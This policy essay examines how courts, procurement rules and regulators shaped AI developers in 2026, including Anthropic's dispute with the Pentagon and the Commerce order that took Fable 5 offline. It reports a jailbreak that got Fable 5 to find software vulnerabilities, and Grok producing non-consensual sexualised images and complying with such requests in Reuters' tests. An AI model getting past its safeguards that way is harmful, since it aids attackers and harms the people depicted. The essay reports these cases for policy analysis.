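Anthropic sued in two places because the two laws send challenges to different courts. As Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains, a challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic went to a trial court in San Francisco to challenge the other designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors.

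| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, for sensitive military systems | FASCSA (2018), for federal purchases of information technology |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
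| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The law requires it to tell Congress which milder measures it considered, but its letters to congressional committees discussed none. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assign that task to its under secretary for intelligence.

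Lin based her finding of retaliation on the officials' own words and conduct. In his assessment, Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, though he had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. The government also conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers.

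In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company did this "with noble intentions", RedState reports, but held that the supplier's motive doesn't matter under FASCSA.

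Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, argues that Congress passed FASCSA to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

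The wording of the two laws explains much of the split, because one refers to "any person" and the other to an adversary, which Anthropic hardly is. It doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about free speech. Lin considered a wider set of actions, including Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts and a ban that reached far beyond military systems. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary decision about whom to buy from. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, so it is hard to believe that he wanted to punish Anthropic with only one of them.

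Henderson's reading of FASCSA also seems better to me than the majority's would suggest.

"Manipulate" can be a neutral word, but in this definition it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which describe hostile acts. A neutral reading would cover nearly every software company, because almost all of them decide what their products will refuse to do. The law also requires that an exclusion be necessary for national security and that milder measures be unavailable. That limit protects suppliers only if judges are willing to question the secretary's judgement on both points.

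### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's notice protections and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation.

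The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with no decision yet announced, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. But the ruling could apply to any technology supplier, so the government's claim that the case lacks broad legal significance is hard to accept.

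The FASCSA designation remains in force for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises military contractors to treat it as an active requirement and to check whether they use Claude indirectly through other products. Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the wider measures, so a defence contractor can use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

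Congress could also settle the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defence bill that would prohibit the government from designating a domestic company a security risk for declining contract terms. The Pentagon could still stop buying from that company.

### Who should decide on lawful uses

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability for military decisions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a critical system it provides.

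Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it could call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible. But an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company's permission, and the offer would have given Anthropic a say in the middle of an operation.

The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a mission was weak. The version of Claude on the military's systems does not change after installation. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government later dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide restrictions in a future version.

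That risk is harder to dismiss because the tests the Pentagon runs on each new version before using it can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. The D.C. Circuit majority considered it reasonable to worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also relied on earlier incidents in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which blocked some of its prompts. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the argument about hidden restrictions applies to Anthropic's competitors too.

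The first of Anthropic's two arguments for its limits was that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without human supervision. A developer is well placed to judge this because it has seen how its model fails, and a supplier of any other weapon part would be expected to warn the buyer about a known defect. The Pentagon could reply that it does its own testing and bears the consequences of a mistake, though civilians near the target bear them too.

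The second argument was that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. US agencies can legally buy some personal data from brokers, such as phone location records. A human analyst could study only a few of these records, but a model could combine millions into profiles of people not suspected of anything. An any-lawful-use term would permit this wherever the law does not yet prohibit it. Anthropic's critics can fairly answer that Congress should close such gaps, but until it does, any limit would have to come from a company.

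The Pentagon's case justifies finding another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it find one. Its case for the designation is weaker. Michael argued on CNBC in November that the department also has to worry about its contractors, since "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, but RedState reports that Anthropic allowed it. Even if some contractors faced such a restriction, the Pentagon could have required them to use software without that restriction, and nothing in the California record shows that it considered this.

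### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound as strict as the ones that led to Anthropic losing its government business.

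The contract language that OpenAI published in February allows use for all lawful purposes. It bars the AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted a limit that would still apply if the rules changed.

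After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new wording is closer to what Anthropic had asked for, although "intentionally" leaves room for data that an agency collects by accident. OpenAI also said it would keep control of its safety system and provide the models only through the cloud. This gives it some technical influence over what the models do, but no right to approve or stop an operation.

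In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral critic, since Anthropic had just lost a customer to OpenAI, but the published wording largely supports him on autonomous weapons.

Google conceded more in the agreement it signed in April over its employees' objections. According to press accounts, the contract states that Google's models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted all lawful uses before Anthropic's deadline.

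These deals gave the Pentagon what bargaining theory calls a good outside option, so Hegseth could do without Anthropic. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, go without the best models or try to compel a company to supply one. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to set their terms of sale jointly, so the developers could not easily have agreed to insist on the same limits. Each of the other developers also stood to gain the business that Anthropic lost.

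Switching was still slow. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, and on 11 September the Pentagon was preparing to move the last of its classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Meanwhile, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war. Anthropic did not try to use the Pentagon's short-term need for Claude as leverage, and offered to help with the transition.

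The government treated Anthropic differently when it had no good substitute for the company's model. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws. The National Security Agency, part of the department that had designated Anthropic a risk, reportedly began using it. Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment". Emerson's theory would predict this, since the government needed Mythos more than another general-purpose model. But Anthropic had no objection to defensive cybersecurity work, so the case doesn't show that the company could have used Mythos to win back its two limits.

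Anthropic also had good alternatives to Pentagon contracts. It went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, with the designation still in force. A start-up that depended on defence contracts could not have refused as Anthropic did, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it would have even more reason to accept whatever the Pentagon asked for.

The Pentagon's pressure changed how developers deploy their models. Anthropic dropped most of its military restrictions during the negotiations, before any designation, and Google agreed to adjust its filters on request. The Pentagon used its position as a buyer to remove protections, whereas school districts and the teachers' union had used theirs to add them. Anthropic kept its two limits, but they apply only to Claude, and the military now does the same work with models from companies that asked for less.

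### Terms for civilian agencies

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, proposed similar terms for civilian purchases. Its draft clause would have required suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also have prohibited the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

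Suppose an immigration agency wants to use a model to read applicants' social media posts and rank the applicants by hostility to the government. A developer's usage policy might forbid this. Under the draft clause, the developer would have to allow it unless it was illegal. The courts might take years to decide whether it was, and the agency could use the model in the meantime.

Other parts of the same draft would have tightened safeguards by barring suppliers from training models on government data and requiring them to report security incidents within 72 hours. The clause would also have made a contractor responsible for the developer whose model it resells, giving contractors a reason to demand more information from developers. These terms resemble what cities have struggled to get on their own. GSA could offer them to every agency at once, but the same clause contained the ban on refusals.

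After suppliers objected, GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of its next contract update. The March text is therefore good evidence of what the government wanted, but not of what developers have agreed to.

Federal rules on "unbiased" AI affect a model's answers more directly. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documentation, including the usage policy and a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

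Some of the order's requirements are useful to any buyer. An agency that answers questions about benefits needs a model that gets the facts right and doesn't push a political opinion, and users should be able to report errors. Neutrality is much harder to define, however. If a model mentions racial discrimination in a history of housing policy, one official may consider the answer accurate and another may consider it ideological. If a supplier breaks the rules and fails to fix the problem, the order lets agencies charge it for the cost of removing its model. A cautious developer may therefore avoid answers that could annoy the officials in charge, even true ones.

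It is uncertain how far such terms will affect the models other customers use. A developer that trains one model for all its customers might adjust it to suit its largest buyer. But Anthropic made separate versions of Claude for national security agencies, so a developer can meet the government's requirements without changing its public product, if the contract pays for the extra work.

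## How regulators change, delay or stop a release

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms if it was willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but it had to obey the order that the Commerce Department sent on 12 June 2026. By that evening, its two newest models were offline for everyone. Regulators rarely start with such a drastic step. They can also persuade, warn, attach conditions or impose fines.

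### Why a regulator needs a last resort

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's tools in a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because regulators should use it most. The levels above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if a company refuses to cooperate and moves back down once the company cooperates. Punishing a company that would have complied anyway costs money and breeds resentment, which leads the company to look for loopholes.

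A regulator's milder steps work because it can threaten a severe penalty. Suppose that fixing a fault would cost a developer $20 million, mostly through a delayed launch, and that the regulator can only impose a fine of $5 million. A developer that cares only about money will pay the fine. If the regulator can instead suspend the model for a month, at a cost to the developer of $400 million, the developer should fix the fault if it thinks the chance of suspension is above 5%. With that power, the regulator may be able to get the fault fixed with a phone call.

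However, the threat only works if the developer believes it. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will seldom dare to use it, and that companies know this. If thousands of hospitals rely on a model, shutting it down would hurt their patients as well as the developer. Fines and partial restrictions are milder steps that the regulator can plausibly take first.

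Frontier AI fits the pyramid imperfectly. A regulator that escalates gradually must be able to tolerate a few early failures, and it can't if the first one might be a catastrophe. Braithwaite accepted that a regulator may sometimes have to start near the top. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the regulator can still fine the developer, but nobody can recall the copies.

Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to see the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and be able to sue if the regulator fails to act. They thought this would keep regulators from growing too close to the companies they oversee. In June 2026, the government and Anthropic negotiated in private.

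### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

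Government officials said they tried persuasion first. One told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Another described the controls to Politico as "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

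The order arrived in a private letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

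Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, and extended this permission to their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. His letter did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

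According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and an older model, Opus 4.8, then answers them. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power to test them.

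Anthropic had a strong reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's products at will.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic says the government first gave it only verbal evidence. When Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating an attack, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that such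 information helps defenders far more than attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about what else an attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself. Officials had some reason for alarm, because Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, and the filters were the main difference between Fable and Mythos.

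Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere and restricting it simply because it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works only against the first ground. Hoefer takes the second ground seriously because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second ground is also easier to apply, since an agency doesn't need up-to-date knowledge of rival models. However, almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous. The government never published which ground it was using.

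The government's motives are also uncertain. Semafor reported that officials worried about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Hoefer notes that the account of a China-linked group gaining access came from a single source, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue with it. Some critics suspected that the government was taking revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later, over a model with similar abilities, is some evidence against revenge, though officials could have had both motives.

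### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. It often sends these letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

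Export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This rule is legally hard to apply to a hosted model like Fable, because users send prompts and get answers without ever receiving the model's weights or code. The government's best reply is that access still transfers part of the technology, because a competitor can collect a huge number of answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

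Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model an export. With ordinary software, a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as an export under the rules.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied equally to civilians in countries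 such as Canada.

No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic's with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike it down. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The department can therefore send a similar letter to another developer. That developer would have to obey an order of doubtful legality or risk criminal penalties while a court decided.

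### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order, President Trump had told agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. His executive order stated that it did not create a mandatory licence. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observed that it nonetheless created the government benchmark that a mandatory system would need for deciding when a model is dangerous.

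OpenAI planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with about 20 vetted partners (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer officials' questions (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*). OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. The government influenced who could use the models and when, but nobody has reported a change to the models themselves. OpenAI complained that this kind of process "keeps the best tools" from users and businesses and said it should not become the long-term default (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze*).

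The administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a benchmark that may be classified. The thresholds and the list of "trusted partners" who get early access are secret, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Companies that the White House did not invite to its meeting on the framework couldn't find out what the framework contained. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models after release, so it does nothing about downloadable Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

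In August, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps had together created a licence, though no single step had. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its newest products, so it was unlikely to treat the government's request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion on the day of the limited launch.

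The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also worries about political abuse, since a president with a secret list could give one party's national committee early access before an election but not the other's.

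Conner is right that OpenAI needed permission in practice, although OpenAI said that cooperating was the best route to a broad release. Two cases are not many, but they fit Ayres and Braithwaite's theory well, because a mild request worked soon after the government had used its last resort. The word "licensing" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. Applicants for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, but a developer facing a secret threshold can do neither, and has to guess which behaviour would lead to another shutdown.

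### Slower powers and local ones

Other authorities have used different powers, some of them nearly as fast. The table compares their results with the American cases.

| Case | What changed | How fast | For how long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | Withdrawn, then returned with a stricter filter | Same evening | 19 days offline | Worldwide |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | Withdrawn, then limited to approved US organisations | Same evening | Two weeks for those organisations, longer for foreign partners | Worldwide |
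| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Launch limited to about 20 partners | Before launch | 13 days | Worldwide |
| EU, Article 93 | No reported restriction or recall | Not yet tested | Not yet tested | EU |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Blocked, then returned with privacy and age measures | About a day | Four weeks offline | Block in Italy; some measures across Europe |
| Grok, 2026 | Limits on sexualised images; national blocks | About two weeks after the images spread | Blocks lasted days or weeks; the limits were incomplete | Blocks in parts of Asia; limits partly by country |
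| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | No product change; a safety committee's power to halt releases secured | Most of a year | No end date | Any OpenAI release |

**The European Union.** Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding. This resembles the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described.

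A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. The Commission has to share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its response before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. The Commission relies on the threat of a fine to enforce even a recall, and a rich developer might choose to pay if leaving the European market would cost it more.

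The Commission's reported enforcement so far has consisted of requests for information, which are among its mildest measures. If it asked a developer to withdraw a hosted model, the developer would probably block European users and keep offering the model elsewhere. That gives the developer some bargaining power, because European businesses would lose a tool that their competitors still had.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT, told people too little about the collection and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a software fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and in April the authority published conditions for ChatGPT's return.

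OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding clearer privacy notices, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and an age question for users in Italy. These changes match the regulator's published list of demands, which is strong evidence that the regulator prompted them. But users could easily give a false age, and OpenAI did not have to retrain the model.

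David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries and estimated that the block cut the Italians' output by about half in the first two working days, after which it recovered. Searches for and use of tools that disguise a user's location rose at the same time. Regulators can therefore easily impose a national block on a hosted model, but users can evade it fairly easily.

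In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over the same conduct. A court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026. OpenAI had made the changes long before then, so the temporary order affected the product more than the fine did. This raises a due process concern, because the authority got most of what it wanted before a court had reviewed its case. OpenAI has since set up its European base in Ireland, which makes the Irish authority its lead privacy regulator and leaves Italy less room to act alone.

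**Grok.** Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs so that the people in them appeared undressed. They posted the requests under pictures of women, and in some cases children, and Grok published the altered images in reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

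X first let only paying subscribers generate images in replies, a step British ministers called insulting. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. On 12 January, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of global revenue. Two days later, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, and would block users from creating such images in places where they are illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February.

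The change can't be credited to any single regulator, because several governments, campaigners and the press were all demanding it. The limits worked badly at first. Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person did not consent. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 later that month, although it had stopped publishing such images in large numbers on X. In March, after the Dutch charity Offlimits sued, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop generating such images of people in the Netherlands without their consent or pay €100,000 a day.

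**OpenAI's restructuring.** The attorneys general of Delaware and California used their power to oversee charities, which is unrelated to AI. OpenAI, which a non-profit controlled, wanted to turn its business into a company that could raise money more easily. It needed the attorneys general not to object, and part of a large investment from SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025. By Emerson's measure, this dependence gave two state officials considerable power over a company they did not otherwise regulate.

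In May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. It said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October, the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the non-profit and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

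Former employees and a coalition of more than 60 California non-profits, who had no power over OpenAI themselves, had pressed the attorneys general to intervene. Their effect is hard to judge because the attorneys general already had a legal duty to protect the charity's assets. No halted release has become public since then, so for now the conditions fail the first question of the test of influence. The conditions would matter most if the committee disagreed with management over a dangerous model.

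### Speed and due process

The best argument for a fast, private order is that some harm can happen too quickly for a slower process to prevent. If a jailbreak had really given the public a model that could break into power grids, attackers could have used it within hours, and the EU's dialogue and hearings would have come too late. Publishing the details would have shown attackers what to try. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wants a transparent process set out in law.

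But most of what was missing in June would have taken little time. The Atlantic Council article proposes that before suspending a widely used model, the government should have to write down its finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. This limit would not have helped Fable's users, who got the model back after 19 days, but it might have helped Mythos's foreign partners, who waited longer and never learned the criteria.

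Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep their hacking benchmarks classified but publish a threshold based on a simple measure, such as computing power, so that developers know whether the government will review a model. Such a threshold would miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, but developers could at least plan their launches around it.

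People outside the United States had the least say. At a G7 lunch in June with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A hospital in Lyon that used Fable lost it because of an American official's letter. Its staff could not read the letter or vote for anyone who might withdraw it.

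Regulators often got their facts from companies. In June the Commerce Department acted on a report from Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and sells its models but also develops competing ones. The department's own testing centre had the skills to check the report, and the Atlantic Council article recommends that the department restrict a model only after a written finding by that centre. This would make the government less dependent on one company's claims, although it would also slow the response to an emergency. The article also warns that developers may share less with the centre if their disclosures can lead to a ban.

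The EU's AI Office depends mainly on developers' own documents until it evaluates a model, and the two attorneys general needed OpenAI's records to judge its plans. Grok, by contrast, published its images on a social network, where regulators, campaigners and the people in the pictures could see them. Reporters could also check whether the promised fix worked, using only an account and photographs of themselves.

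## Where influence fails because the developer controls the technology

Outsiders often have much less leverage than the reporters who tested Grok. A developer can change a model after a customer has agreed to use it, or keep a model inside the company, where nobody else sees it. Once it publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Developers also help write the rules they follow, and their models may eventually do the work that employees now threaten to withhold.

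### Changes after the agreement

Suppose an insurer and its union test a hosted model, then agree on which claims it may handle. If the developer later replaces the model, the agreement still stands, but it is based on tests of a model the insurer no longer uses.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tried to measure how long such results last. Facchini asked models from five providers how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Every model favoured graduates of elite universities. But developers had retired two of the four models from the first round within a year, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but the average extra investment it gave elite graduates fell from about €17,000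 to €13,000. Facchini could not establish why, and having so few repeat runs makes it hard to tell how much a model's answers vary when nobody has changed it.

Facchini also read the public terms of six companies. None of the standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or sets a fixed notice period for changes. Companies instead promise notice in online documentation, which they can edit. OpenAI and Mistral state six months for generally available models, but each gave three months for the model in the study. Anthropic states 60 days, and Google states no period for stable versions. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, so a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have known about the switch. Large customers may have better terms in private contracts.

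Retirement is more abrupt for a hosted model than for ordinary software, where a customer can usually keep the old version while adapting to the new one. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, points out that every request to a hosted model fails from the shutdown date. Some of the applications showed users the error as if the model had written it.

Outsiders can't easily check for smaller changes either. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one that was safety-tested. Six of the nine have terms that restrict performance comparisons or competitive use, which may discourage outside testing. The study used only public information, so a regulator with the power to inspect a developer's systems could learn more.

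Users can sometimes delay a model's removal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after an outcry. OpenAI (2026) attributes the reversal to feedback from subscribers who needed more time to change how they worked and preferred the older model's conversational style. ITPro reported that Sam Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice on 29 January 2026, then removed the model permanently.

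*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed almost 62,000 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Users objected to changes in the model's behaviour as well as to its removal. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The campaign passes the first two questions of the test of influence, because OpenAI restored access and itself named the cause. But the concession lasted only about six months.

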